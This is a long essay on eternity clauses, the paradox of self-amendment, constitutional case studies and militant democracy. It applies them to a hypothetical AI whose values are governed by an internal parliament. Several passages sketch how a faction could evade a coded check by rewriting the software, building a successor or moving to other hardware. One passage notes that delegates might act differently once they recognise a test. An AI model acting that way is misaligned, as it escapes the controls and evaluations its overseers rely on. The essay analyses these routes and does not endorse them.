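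In the AI's parliament, self-embracing power would let the delegates adopt an eternity clause, but it would also let them dissolve the parliament. Continuing power would make dissolution invalid, but the delegates could still require a two-thirds majority for some changes, since Hart thought continuing power rules out only restrictions that no later vote can remove.

Continuing power looks like the better choice for a parliament that should last, but it depends on at least one unchangeable rule, which forbids each session from reducing the power of the next. That rule is an eternity clause, so somebody has to enforce it. It protects only the legal power to decide, so it wouldn't stop bloc A from launching its self-copying probes.

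### Ross's paradox

The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that logic itself prevents the highest rule for making changes from changing under its own authority. Suppose the AI's parliament wants to replace its two-thirds requirement with three-quarters. Ross would set out the change as a deduction:

1. A change to the rules is valid if and only if two-thirds of the delegates vote for it.
2. Seventy of the 100 delegates have voted for a new rule, under which a change is valid if and only if three-quarters vote for it.
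3. Therefore the new rule is valid.

A later change with 70 votes would be valid under the rule in line 1 but invalid under the new rule. The conclusion therefore contradicts a premise, which can't happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. The new rule also doesn't meet its own requirement, since it passed with only 70 votes.

Ross needs three assumptions to get from this to a legal conclusion. The first is that a new rule becomes law only if it can be deduced from law already in force. The second is that the old and new rules contradict each other even though they are never in force together. The third is that whatever is logically impossible is also legally impossible.

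Most people who hear the argument reject the second assumption. The old rule holds until the vote and the new one afterwards, so the two don't seem to contradict each other. Ross replied that separate dates only prevent a conflict between two laws in force, while the deduction still needs the old rule as a premise and the new one as its conclusion. Suber accepts this reply, but it works only if the premise doesn't include a date. "Until noon, a change takes two-thirds" is consistent with "from noon, a change takes three-quarters". Programmers rely on this when they write *x* = *x* + 1, which is false for every number as an equation but works as an instruction to replace the old value of *x* with a new one.

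Hart rejected the first assumption. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber quotes his objection that using a legislative power to introduce a new rule is not a deductive inference. Suber adds that if every law had to follow from an earlier one, each would need an infinite series of earlier laws, which no legal system has.

Suber also rejects the third assumption. He says that changing an amendment rule under its own authority may well be self-contradictory, but 47 of the 50 American states have done it and no court has objected. Ross could answer that the courts were wrong, but lawyers and officials would still treat the new rules as law.

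Ross knew that countries change their amendment rules, so he proposed an unwritten, unchangeable rule above every constitution. It requires people to obey the authority that the constitution sets up until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor. Suber sees no evidence for such a rule except that Ross's theory needs it. Even if it existed, it wouldn't protect the AI's parliament. If bloc A passed a motion giving all power to a program it had designed, the parliament would have named that program as its successor, and the rule would require obeying it.

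#### Can a clause refer to itself?

Ross's second argument was that a sentence about itself has no meaning. In "This statement is false", the words "this statement" refer to a sentence that again contains "this statement", and so on without end, so nobody ever learns which claim is supposed to be false. Double entrenchment relies on a clause that protects itself, and because that clause also refers to itself, on his view it has no meaning either.

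Hart replied that such a clause also refers to other things. "Changing clause 1 or this clause takes two-thirds of the delegates" has a definite meaning because of clause 1, so its reference to itself has something definite to refer to. Ross responded by limiting his ban to sentences that refer only to themselves, so the ban does not apply to double entrenchment.

### Who has to accept the rule

On the view that Suber develops from Hart, a rule is law because officials apply it and the people it governs go along with it, not because it was deduced from earlier rules. Most of the time they accept whatever the existing procedure produces. But if they accept a change that breaks the procedure, that change becomes law too. Hart wrote that "all that succeeds is success" when courts settle basic constitutional questions for the first time.

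In New Mexico, for example, two attorneys general had concluded, for different reasons, that legislators could not propose constitutional amendments in even-numbered years. In 1970 the legislators proposed eight. The attorney general stood by his opinion but doubted that a court would strike down amendments that the voters had ratified.

*The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (Suber, 1990) concludes that law can tolerate paradox but not rules that nobody can ever change. A clause can be worded to forbid its own repeal, but the wording has force only while enough people are willing to treat a forbidden repeal as void. Suber's evidence comes mostly from amendments that nobody challenged, so it shows that officials can ignore a logical puzzle. It is weaker evidence that they would ignore a clear ban when someone asks them to enforce it, and judges in New South Wales did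 enforce one.

Suber also invented a game about this, Nomic, which appears in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). On each turn, a player proposes a rule change and the others vote on it. Some rules start as "mutable" and others as "immutable", but even the immutable rules can be changed. The players must first vote unanimously to make an immutable rule mutable, and they can then amend or repeal it like any other mutable rule. From the third round of turns, a simple majority is enough for this second step unless the players have decided otherwise.

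One of Nomic's immutable rules requires that rule changes never become completely impossible. Players can repeal even this rule if they all agree to make it mutable. The unanimity requirement is itself immutable, so it has double entrenchment and a majority can't remove it first. Nomic also guards against the New Mexico problem by requiring any proposal to make an immutable rule mutable to be explicit. But players may still want to end the game, because if further play becomes impossible, the first player who can't complete a turn wins.

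### When the rule is program code

In New South Wales, nobody could be sure the bills would go no further until two councillors sued and a court issued an injunction. An AI's parliament could run on a program that discards any motion to change clause 1 or clause 2 unless it has 67 votes. No judge would need to agree, and the delegates couldn't get an exception by arguing for one. Whether this makes repeal impossible depends on which of three meanings of "impossible" is used.

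| Kind of impossibility | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The description of the act contradicts itself | A motion passes and fails in the same vote |
| Legal | Nothing anyone does would count as the act under the rules | Parliament repeals section 7A without a referendum |
| Physical | Nobody has the means to bring the result about | Delegates try to change a program that they and the AI have no way to reach |

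Ross thought that changing the highest amendment rule under its own authority was logically impossible. Even if he was right, people could still ignore the old rule and follow a new one. Repealing section 7A without a referendum was legally impossible, but the president of the Council could physically have carried the bill to the governor. Program code can turn a legal barrier into a physical one, but only for people and systems that can't get around the program.

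Bloc A has several ways around it. If the AI can install software on its own computers, A can pass an ordinary motion to update the parliament's program, and the new version can leave out the check. If the check also covers updates, A can propose that the AI build a successor without a parliament, or transfer its work to a data centre that runs A's own program. The old parliament could then keep meeting, with both clauses intact, but no machine would carry out its decisions.

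People outside the program can do the same. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the program of The DAO, an early DAO on the Ethereum blockchain, and took tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Nobody could edit the program, so most of the people who ran Ethereum's software switched to a version that moved the tokens to where their owners could recover them. A minority kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Suber's point about acceptance applies too, because the program's rules held only on the computers whose owners kept running the old version.

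Engineers could make replacement much harder by storing the check in hardware that the AI can't rewrite, and by designing the AI's equipment to ignore commands that haven't passed the check. This would also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the program requires 67 votes to change clause 1 or clause 2, because the parliament had 100 delegates when the program was written. Several value systems later lose all credence, and the parliament shrinks to 60 delegates. No motion to change either clause could then pass, even with every delegate in favour. A court would probably read the requirement as two-thirds of the current members, but the program would still require 67 votes.

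The designers could give someone a key for repairing such errors. If the delegates hold it and can use it by simple majority, bloc A can use it to remove the check. If people outside the AI hold it, bloc A needs their help to remove the check, but those people can end the parliament without any delegate's vote.

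## Have eternity clauses held?

France had an eternity clause when its parliament gave all powers to Marshal Pétain in July 1940. Republicans had added it in 1884 to stop monarchists from restoring a king, and it forbade any change to the republican form of government. But no court could strike down a vote that broke it. The day after the vote, Pétain declared himself head of the "French State".

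These clauses have become much more common since then. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, by the constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai, finds them in 17% of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013.

Counts of how many constitutions now in force contain eternity clauses differ. *Eternity Clause* (Witkowski and Serowaniec, 2021) gives 59 out of 193, or 30.6%, while another count gives 42% of its sample. Part of the gap seems to come from how constitutions are categorized, since Witkowski and Serowaniec separately list 12 that combine different kinds of limits on amendment. If those 12 also contain eternity clauses, the total is 71, or about 37%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of sample and from borderline cases. Even Germany's clause, the most famous, is borderline, because another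 article lets the German people replace the whole constitution.

Many of these clauses have little to do with voting. Witkowski and Serowaniec's examples include a state religion in Iran and an official language in Algeria. So only some of the countries counted have tried to make democracy itself permanent, and few of those have faced a majority that wanted to end it.

### What Germany put beyond amendment

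The drafters of West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, wanted to prevent another Enabling Act. Two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the upper house, which represents the states, can change most of the text. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which the people exercise their authority through elections and other votes.

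| What Article 79(3) protects | What an amendment can still change |
|---|---|
| Elections, and the rule that state authority comes from the people | The voting system, the size of parliament and the length of future terms |
| The division into states | The number of states and their borders |
| The states' part in making laws | How the upper house works |
| Human dignity | The details of most individual rights |

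The drafters didn't think a clause could stop a dictator. Thomas Dehler, later justice minister, told his colleagues that it would deprive a future dictatorship of its "mask of legality". That could matter a great deal if Arnold Brecht was right that German officials obeyed Hitler because his takeover looked legal.

The Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether laws and amendments comply with the Basic Law, has usually read the clause narrowly. A 1968 amendment let the state intercept letters and telephone calls without telling the person concerned, and allowed review by a body chosen by parliament to replace review by a court. The court upheld the amendment in 1970 by five votes to three. The majority thought Article 79(3) should stop parliament from abolishing the constitutional order by amendment, but should let it modify even basic principles within that order. In 2004 the court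 upheld an amendment that allowed the police to bug homes, but found that parts of the law implementing it violated human dignity.

The court has been stricter about transfers of power. In 2009 it accepted the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers, but held that the Bundestag must keep enough important decisions for German elections to matter. Two years later, in a case about loans to Greece and other euro countries, it added that the Bundestag must keep control of the budget and may not commit to open-ended payments that others decide on.

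This reading would help against a motion that abolishes voting in substance but keeps the sessions. Suppose bloc A moves that the AI's parliament keep meeting but send every important decision to a program A designed. A clause that only required regular votes would allow this, but one read in the German way would not, because the parliament would have nothing important left to decide.

Article 79(3) has never been tested against the threat it was written to stop. No party hoping to end democracy has come near two-thirds of the Bundestag since 1949, and the court has yet to strike down an amendment under the article. German democracy has lasted, but the clause may have contributed little to that.

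### Amending a constitution or replacing it

Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Most German lawyers think it protects itself by implication, since otherwise parliament could repeal it first and then do what it had forbidden. Politicians in other countries have done this with similar clauses. Roznai (2014) notes on the website Constitutional Change that most of the world's unamendable provisions do not protect themselves and can in practice be amended.

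Portugal's constitution, written after the 1974 revolution, placed 15 subjects beyond amendment, including collective ownership of the main means of production. This became awkward after Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986. In 1989, parliament amended the list and then changed the economic rules that the list had protected. Few people would now want the original clause back. If it had also protected itself from amendment, a temporary political programme would have been much harder to remove.

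Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides for its own replacement. Article 146 originally said that the Basic Law would lapse when "a constitution freely adopted by the German people" took effect, which was meant to happen when East and West Germany reunited. But in 1990 East Germany joined under the existing Basic Law, and parliament kept Article 146, adding a few words to say that the Basic Law now applied to the whole German people.

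German lawyers disagree about what remains of Article 146. Some think reunification fulfilled its purpose, so it no longer applies. Others think the German people can still adopt a new constitution but must respect the principles in Article 79(3), because the parliament that reworded Article 146 in 1990 was itself bound by those principles and couldn't free anyone else from them. A third view is that Article 79(3) restricts only amendments to the Basic Law, so it can't bind a people adopting a new constitution. In the Lisbon case, the court held that Germany could join a European federal state only if the German people decided to do so under a new constitution. It left open whether the people would still have to respect dignity, freedom and equality when adopting one.

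Roznai's doctoral thesis (2014) builds a theory on this distinction. A people that makes a constitution uses what Roznai calls primary constituent power. A parliament that amends the constitution uses a secondary power granted by that constitution, so it must stay within the terms of the grant. Roznai places amendment procedures on a spectrum, from a vote of the sitting parliament to procedures that involve the people much more fully. The closer a procedure comes to the people making a constitution afresh, the fewer limits there should be on what it can change.

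Witkowski and Serowaniec agree that an eternity clause can't restrict the people who write a new constitution. They also describe a debate in France in 1992, when the country was amending its constitution to ratify the Maastricht Treaty. The French clause protecting the republic had survived into the 1958 constitution, but French legal writers came to accept that the sovereign people could ultimately override it.

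The distinction is hard to apply when a sitting parliament claims to be making a new constitution. Hungary had no eternity clause, but a 1995 rule required four-fifths of its parliament to agree on how to prepare a new constitution. In 2010, the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into just over two-thirds of the seats. That was enough to amend the constitution, including the four-fifths rule. The new majority repealed the rule that July and passed its own constitution the following April, without a referendum.

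Roznai's theory would treat the delegates in an AI's parliament as an amending body, because their power comes from whoever designed the parliament. Even a vote of 100 to 0 to dissolve it would exceed that power. The designers, or the people the AI serves, would be like the people who can make a new constitution. This is an argument by analogy, and it settles only who is entitled to replace the parliament. If the AI carries out whatever the delegates pass, bloc A can still dissolve the parliament by calling its motion a new constitution.

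### India's unwritten limit

India's constitution contains no eternity clause. Parliament can amend it if two-thirds of the members voting in each house agree and they make up a majority of all the members of that house. Some changes also need the approval of half the state legislatures. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Congress party won about two-thirds of the seats in the lower house in 1971 and passed amendments that widened Parliament's power to change the constitution.

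Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery, challenged these amendments along with land reforms in the state of Kerala. In April 1973 the Supreme Court ruled seven to six that Parliament could amend any provision but couldn't alter the constitution's "basic structure".

The argument starts with the word "amend". An amended constitution is still the same constitution, and one that loses its identity has been replaced rather than amended. The constitution gave Parliament only a power to amend, so Parliament can't use that power to destroy the constitution. Justice Khanna, whose vote decided the case, said that Parliament could not, for example, turn the democracy into a dictatorship or a hereditary monarchy, or abolish its own two houses.

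The idea had come partly from Germany. In a 1965 lecture in India, the German scholar Dieter Conrad asked whether a ruling party that saw its majority shrinking could transfer the power of amendment to the president, who would act on the prime minister's advice. Bloc A is in almost exactly that party's position. Conrad knew that most German lawyers before 1933 had seen no limit on what an amendment could do. Khanna quoted him in the judgment.

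The six dissenting judges found no such limit in the text. The amendment article allowed Parliament to add to, vary or repeal "any provision", and the constitution's drafters could have included an eternity clause if they had wanted one. The judges in the majority also gave different lists of basic features, so Parliament couldn't be sure in advance what it was forbidden to do. *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria, 2018), a study of similar doctrines in India, Colombia and Benin, reports the criticism that such limits are undemocratic because they restrict an elected parliament. This criticism is weakest when the amendment would end elections, since Parliament's own authority depends on them.

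#### The doctrine under pressure

Gandhi's government reacted at once by passing over the three judges next in seniority, all from the majority, and making A. N. Ray, one of the dissenters, chief justice.

In June 1975 a lower court annulled Gandhi's election to Parliament for breaches of electoral law. Within two weeks the government declared a state of emergency and began jailing opponents. In August, Parliament passed an amendment that took disputes over a prime minister's election away from the courts and declared Gandhi's election valid. The amendment took effect the day before the Supreme Court was due to hear her appeal.

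Four of the five judges who heard the case had dissented in 1973, but the court treated the basic structure doctrine as binding. In November it struck down the part of the amendment that protected Gandhi's election. Khanna reasoned that free and fair elections are part of the basic structure. But Gandhi kept her seat, because Parliament had also rewritten the electoral law retroactively, and the judges accepted the new version. She therefore did not have to choose between obeying the doctrine and staying in office.

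A year later Parliament tried to override the doctrine with the 42nd Amendment, which declared that Parliament's power to amend the constitution had no limit and that no court could question an amendment. The Supreme Court struck down both provisions in 1980, in a case brought by the owners of a textile company called Minerva Mills. Chief Justice Chandrachud, another of the dissenters from 1973, wrote that Parliament couldn't use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one.

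This reasoning also blocks the two-step attack that Australian legislatures had used. The limit on amendment is itself part of the basic structure, so Parliament can't begin by removing the limit. The judges had created double entrenchment even though the constitution contained no eternity clause.

It's harder to say how much the doctrine helped Indian democracy. Parliament put off the election due in 1976 by using emergency powers already in the constitution, and in the same year the Supreme Court ruled that people jailed during the emergency couldn't challenge their detention. Voting resumed because Gandhi called an election for March 1977, and she left office when she lost. She was prime minister again when the court ruled in Minerva Mills, and her government accepted the ruling. The doctrine had also survived about four years of hostile government before the 1977 election, but that government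 never simply ignored the court.

### When judges block an amendment

A written clause in the Czech constitution forbids changes to "the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law". The Czech Constitutional Court first used it in 2009, as Preuss (2019) describes in *The Eternity Clause*. The government had lost its majority and the opposition couldn't form another government. The two main parties agreed to pass a one-off constitutional law that shortened parliament's term and allowed an early election. A member of parliament, Miloš Melčák, complained to the court, which annulled both the law and the president's decision to call the election.

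The case shows that judges can use an eternity clause to overrule parties large enough to change the constitution. It also shows how broadly judges can apply one, since nobody was trying to end voting and the ruling itself delayed an election. Parliament responded within days by adopting a permanent rule that allowed it to dissolve itself, but one of the parties then changed its mind, and the election took place on schedule in 2010.

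Preuss thinks the court has since become less willing to take such dramatic steps. By contrast, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down a constitutional amendment in January 2019, even though Slovakia's constitution has no eternity clause. In 2020, Slovakia's parliament responded by amending the constitution to bar that court from reviewing constitutional laws.

### How presidents got past the clause

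Countries that have recently emerged from war or dictatorship often make presidential term limits unamendable. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu 2017) explains that the drafters want to protect the fundamentals of a hard-won political deal. Niger, Honduras and El Salvador all had such a clause, and in each country a president stayed on anyway. A second or third term doesn't end voting, but these cases are better tests of eternity clauses than Germany because people in power had a strong motive to defeat the clause.

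#### Niger, 2009

Niger's constitution of 1999 limited presidents to two five-year terms, and Article 136 forbade revising that limit. President Mamadou Tandja's second term was due to end in December 2009. He proposed a referendum to replace the constitution rather than amend it. The new constitution would give him three more years and then let him run again as often as he liked.

In May the Constitutional Court advised that the referendum would be unlawful, and Tandja dissolved parliament the next day. In June the court annulled his decree calling the referendum. Tandja assumed emergency powers, dissolved the court and appointed another. The referendum took place in August. The opposition boycotted it, and officials reported a yes vote of more than 90%.

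The clause did give the judges clear grounds for refusing, and by removing the judges Tandja gave up any appearance of legality. Dehler had hoped for this effect in Germany. Soldiers overthrew Tandja in February 2010, and Niger returned to elected government the following year under a constitution that again made the two-term limit unamendable. Another coup ended elected government in 2023. An eternity clause may have made it easier to see what Tandja was doing, but it offered no protection against soldiers who didn't claim to be following the constitution.

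#### Honduras, 2015

The Honduran constitution of 1982 barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. A separate article forbade any reform of this ban or of the article itself. Officials who proposed changing the ban would lose their posts at once. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents argued that he was seeking re-election, and the army removed him and flew him out of the country.

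In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president of Honduras in 2014. In April 2015 the new chamber ruled that the ban on re-election and the part of the eternity clause that protected it could not be applied, because both violated the rights to free speech and political participation. Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

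Nobody had amended the Honduran constitution. The judges claimed the power to decide that part of its text had no force because it conflicted with something more fundamental. Indian judges had used a power much like this against new amendments, to defend the basic structure, but the Honduran judges applied it to the original constitution, including its eternity clause. Double entrenchment doesn't protect against this, because a judge can set a clause aside without repealing it.

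There was also a respectable argument for the ruling, since the ban punished politicians for proposing a change, which is hard to reconcile with free speech. Elections continued, and an opposition candidate, Xiomara Castro, won the presidency in 2021.

#### El Salvador, 2021–25

Article 248 of El Salvador's constitution forbade changes to the form of government, the national territory and the rules on "alternation" in the presidency. Any other amendment had to pass two successive legislatures, the second by a two-thirds majority, so that voters would normally have a say in between.

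President Nayib Bukele's party won a large majority in 2021. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled four months later that a president could run for a second term in a row, and Bukele won one in February 2024.

The legislature next changed the amendment procedure. In April 2024, in its last days, it approved an amendment that would allow a single legislature to change the constitution with three-quarters of its votes. Voters had already elected the next legislature in February, so they had no chance to react to the proposal. The new legislature ratified the change in January 2025. On 31 July it used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and bring the next presidential election forward from 2029 to 2027. The vote was 57 to 3, and the whole process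 took one day.

Article 248 did not expressly protect the amendment procedure, so the first change resembled Queensland's repeal of its unprotected two-thirds rule. The second change is harder to defend because it concerned alternation in office, which the article had placed beyond amendment by any procedure. Supporters could argue that alternation survives as long as voters can choose someone else. The judges who might have rejected that argument had lost their posts four years earlier.

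In each of these countries, politicians had replaced or removed judges before the clause failed. India's government had promoted judges it preferred, but it left the rest of the court in place. Four cases can't prove that this determined whether the clause held, since the countries also differed in wealth, party strength and much else. But by analogy, bloc A would do better to capture the program that decides whether a motion is allowed than to argue about the clause's wording.

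### A clause against an army

Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments aimed at ending the country's independence or violating its territorial indivisibility. In early 2014 Russian forces took control of Crimea, and the Crimean parliament called a referendum on joining Russia. Ukraine's Constitutional Court ruled the referendum unconstitutional on 14 March, but it took place two days later. On 20 March the court ruled Crimea's declaration of independence unconstitutional, but Russia was already annexing the peninsula.

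Roznai and Suteu (2015) conclude in *The Eternal Territory?* that eternity clauses protecting territory are especially ineffective because they are exposed to secession and to annexation by force. Even Ukraine's constitutional court, which had wide powers, could not enforce such a clause against people who didn't accept the court's authority.

The clause still prevented any Ukrainian parliament from lawfully giving the territory away under the existing constitution. Later that month the United Nations General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's borders, but it relied on international law and could have done so without the clause.

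An internal parliament would be in a similar position if someone outside the AI seized its computers, or copied the AI and removed the parliament from the copy. Rules about motions wouldn't stop that person, because they wouldn't need to pass one.

### Do eternity clauses prolong democracy?

There is little direct evidence. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer*, which uses data on the leaders of all independent states from 1875 to 2015, finds that changing the constitution considerably helps authoritarian leaders stay in power. That is a reason to make some changes harder. But the paper doesn't compare countries with and without eternity clauses, and leaders who can change a constitution may be stronger to begin with.

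A simple comparison of countries would also mislead, because countries don't adopt these clauses at random. Many did so after a dictatorship collapsed, when democracy was still fragile. Suppose an eternity clause lowers the chance that democracy fails within ten years from 40% to 30% in fragile countries, and from 4% to 2% in secure ones. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 countries with a clause are fragile, but only 20 of the 100 without one are. Democracy would then fail in about 24 of the countries with a clause and 11 of those without. Clauses would appear to double the risk of failure, even though they lowered it in both fragile and secure countries.

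The bias can also make clauses look more effective than they are. A people deeply committed to democracy may be more likely both to adopt a clause and to keep its democracy, and the clause would then get credit for the effect of that commitment. Researchers could try to compare countries that were equally fragile at the start, but commitment is difficult to measure. They also can't observe the majorities that a clause deterred from abolishing elections, while every clause that failed is on record.

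The most important case is Germany, whose 1919 constitution had no eternity clause. According to Preuss, the legal scholars Fox and Nolte speculate that if it had contained one, Hitler would have had to break it openly, and his rise to power might have failed. France's experience in 1940 counts against this, since France had such a clause and few members of the National Assembly let it stop them. But France had just lost a war and had no court that could enforce the clause, whereas Germany in 1933 was at peace and its officials cared a great deal about legality.

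Preuss thinks these clauses are safe only if most of the political elite and most of the public share the values they protect. That fits the cases but leaves open how much a clause adds once people share those values. It may add most when people are willing to defend the rules but unsure whether anyone has broken them, because a forbidden vote is a clear violation that they can refuse to accept.

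The designers of an internal parliament could test this by experiment, which students of constitutions can't do. They could run many copies of the parliament, give a random half an eternity clause and compare how many of each kind survived. Random assignment would remove the selection problem, but delegates that recognised the test might behave differently once the stakes were real.

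## May a parliament exclude delegates who would abolish it?

An eternity clause matters only when someone tries to break it, and by then that person may be powerful enough to replace the judges, as politicians in Niger and El Salvador did. Militant democracy tries to stop such people before they gain that power. In the AI's parliament, it might mean unseating bloc A while it has only 40 delegates, before it reaches the 51 votes needed to end voting.

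### The case for exclusion

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who left for the United States after the Nazis took power, coined the term "militant democracy" in 1937. Cliteur and Rijpkema explain in *The Foundations of Militant Democracy* (2012) that he saw fascism as a technique for winning power rather than a set of ideas. Fascists used free speech to discredit parliament, freedom of assembly to organise against it and elections to enter it. Loewenstein wanted democracies to prevent this by law, and wrote that democracy "cannot be blamed if it learns from its ruthless enemy".

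He had more trouble explaining what gives a democracy the right to do this. He compared it to a war, when states commonly suspend some constitutional rights. Cliteur and Rijpkema find the comparison weak, because the enemy in a war is another state, while a lawful party consists of the democracy's own citizens using rights the democracy gave them. In 1938 Loewenstein counted a movement as subversive only if it was prepared to use violence, which left out any movement that sought a majority at the ballot box. Bloc A would not fit this definition, since it needs only votes.

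The philosopher Karl Popper gave the problem its best-known form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates people who want to destroy tolerance, they may succeed, so Popper claimed a right not to tolerate them. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while people could still answer them with arguments and public opinion kept them in check. He meant the right to be used mainly against people who refused to argue and taught their followers to use fists or pistols instead. It would not apply to bloc A either, if bloc A argues politely before it votes.

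Popper also discussed a paradox that he traced to Plato, in which the majority decides that a tyrant should rule. He avoided it by defining democracy as a system in which people can remove their government without bloodshed, rather than as majority rule. A democrat can then oppose a vote for tyranny without contradiction.

The Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh had already dealt with the lawful majority in his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam in 1936. He set violent parties aside, because any state may treat them as enemies. He asked instead about a party that wins elections, changes the constitution by the correct procedure and so ends democracy. He had once believed that a democracy must let such a party try. The legal philosopher Rijpkema (2015), in *Weerbare democratie*, develops van den Bergh's reason for changing his mind into a full theory, which can be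 set out in five steps:

1. In a democracy, the people live with the results of their decisions and can reverse them.
2. This ability to correct mistakes is essential to democracy and a large part of its value.
3. Abolishing democracy is the one decision that destroys this ability, so the people can't peacefully reverse it.
4. A procedure doesn't have to allow the one use of it that destroys what makes it valuable.
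5. A democracy may therefore refuse to let anyone abolish it, and may ban a party that tries.

Rijpkema, in *Militant Democracy beyond Loewenstein*, notes that the French jurist Milan Markovitch had made nearly the same argument in 1933. Markovitch thought the law should allow every reaction against the existing system except one that prevents any further reaction.

Step 4 is the easiest to reject. John Stuart Mill defended something like it when he argued that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. A critic could reply that a free people may give up its freedom along with anything else it owns. This reply is weaker when the decision also binds people who voted against it or who weren't yet born.

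Rijpkema derives only three principles from the theory: voters must be able to judge the government in free and regular elections, parties must be able to compete, and people must be free to criticise and suggest alternatives. A party that respects these principles may campaign for a king with ceremonial duties, for much lower pensions or for laws that most people find cruel. In the AI's parliament, bloc A could spend the entire budget on its own projects in every session, and the theory would not justify excluding it.

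Elsewhere in the lecture, Van den Bergh argued that parties should also have to accept certain basic moral and legal principles before they could compete. Rijpkema drops this requirement because a longer list of principles would give governments more excuses to ban their rivals.

### Kelsen's refusal

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that a democracy must not defend itself in this way. In a 1932 essay, he admitted that democracy protects itself against its opponents less than any other form of government, but he held that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. He wrote that its supporters should stay "faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking". He never changed his mind, even after he lost his professorship in Cologne the next year because of his Jewish origins.

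*The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume, 2026) traces this refusal to Kelsen's wider theory of democracy. Kelsen believed that nobody can know which values are absolutely right, so a state should treat all political opinions equally. It should let the majority decide, so that as few people as possible live under laws they oppose. He also expected majorities to compromise with minorities, and he wanted every conviction to have a fair chance in open debate. He tolerated only peaceful opinions, so he did not object to punishing a coup.

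Baume thinks Kelsen was too optimistic. Kelsen never really explained why a majority would compromise, and some minorities have no prospect of becoming a majority. He also acknowledged that expressing an opinion is hard to separate from preparing to act on it.

Rijpkema's theory suggests a reply that starts from Kelsen's own view that any human judgement may be mistaken. If he is right, that is a reason to hear every opinion, but also a reason not to let any decision become final. Kelsen wanted the law to match the wishes of as many people as possible. After a vote to end voting, the law can keep matching the majority's wishes only if people never change their minds. Similarly, B and C have seats in the example because the AI is uncertain which values are right, and that uncertainty is also a reason not to let A take their seats away for good.

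This reply answers only part of Kelsen's objection. A government that bans the most popular party is ruling against the wishes of a large part of the population, and may have to keep doing so for years. Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist who doesn't reject militant democracy, thinks its critics should start from the danger that governments will become like their enemies in the course of fighting them.

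Alexander Kirshner, another political theorist, tries to limit this danger by giving opponents of democracy the same right to take part in politics as everyone else. Nitzschner's *Democratising militant democracy?* explains that, under Kirshner's theory, a state may intervene once a group interferes with other people's participation, but only to restore it. Kirshner also insists that every ban, even on a tiny party, has "democratic costs", so a government should never treat a ban as purely beneficial.

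### Who names the enemy?

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman are among the few political theorists today who side with Kelsen. They argue that naming democracy's enemies is always partly arbitrary. A vote can't settle who belongs to the political community, because someone must already have decided who may take part in that vote.

The same problem can arise in the AI's parliament. Suppose blocs A, B and C have 45, 30 and 25 seats, and A moves to exclude B while C objects. The motion fails by 55 to 45 if B's delegates may vote on their own exclusion, and passes by 45 to 25 if they may not. A separate vote on whether B may vote would raise the same question.

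Baume disagrees with Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman and cites a Swiss referendum of February 2020, in which a majority extended the law against racism to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. In her view, this shows that voters can decide democratically which views are acceptable. But the voters only limited what people may do and say in public. Nobody lost the right to vote, so the referendum didn't involve deciding who could take part.

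Kirshner and Rijpkema can reduce the arbitrary element, but not remove it, by giving judges a more definite question. Kirshner asks whether a group is interfering with other people's participation, and Rijpkema asks whether a party threatens elections, competition or free speech. A judge may still answer wrongly, but other people can check the answer against evidence.

Kirshner's and Rijpkema's tests can give different results for bloc A. If A behaves correctly until the day it moves to close the parliament, it interferes with nobody before then, so Kirshner's condition might be met only when it is too late. Rijpkema's test is based on what a party threatens to do, so it allows earlier action but relies more on guesses about the future.

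### When the government bans its rivals

Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman also warn that those in power could use militant democracy against rivals who threaten only their jobs. The government would then do the same harm as democracy's enemies. In 1933, for instance, the Nazis kept the Communists out of the Reichstag.

Turkey banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019, according to a study cited in Suteu's *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024). In another study, Turkey accounted for 16 of the 52 bans in Europe between 1983 and 2015. Most of the Turkish cases involved Kurdish parties, which judges considered a threat to territorial unity, or parties they considered a threat to secularism. The constitution forbids amending either principle. Some of the banned parties had been in government.

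Rijpkema's first protection against abuse is the short list of grounds for a ban. Many of the Turkish bans would probably fail his test, because a party can want Kurdish independence or a larger public role for Islam and still respect elections. He also wants several levels of independent courts to consider each case, and an international court such as the European Court of Human Rights to review it. He thinks the request for a ban should come from someone at a distance from politics, so he prefers the Dutch system, in which the public prosecutor applies, to the German one, in which politicians do. He admits that this distance is partly imaginary, since the prosecutor answers to a minister.

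An internal parliament may have no independent courts or international review, which would make the power to exclude especially dangerous, because removing rival delegates is itself one of the five ways to abolish the parliament. If A can decide who counts as an enemy of voting, it can accuse B, remove B's 30 delegates and claim to be defending the parliament.

### Party bans in Germany

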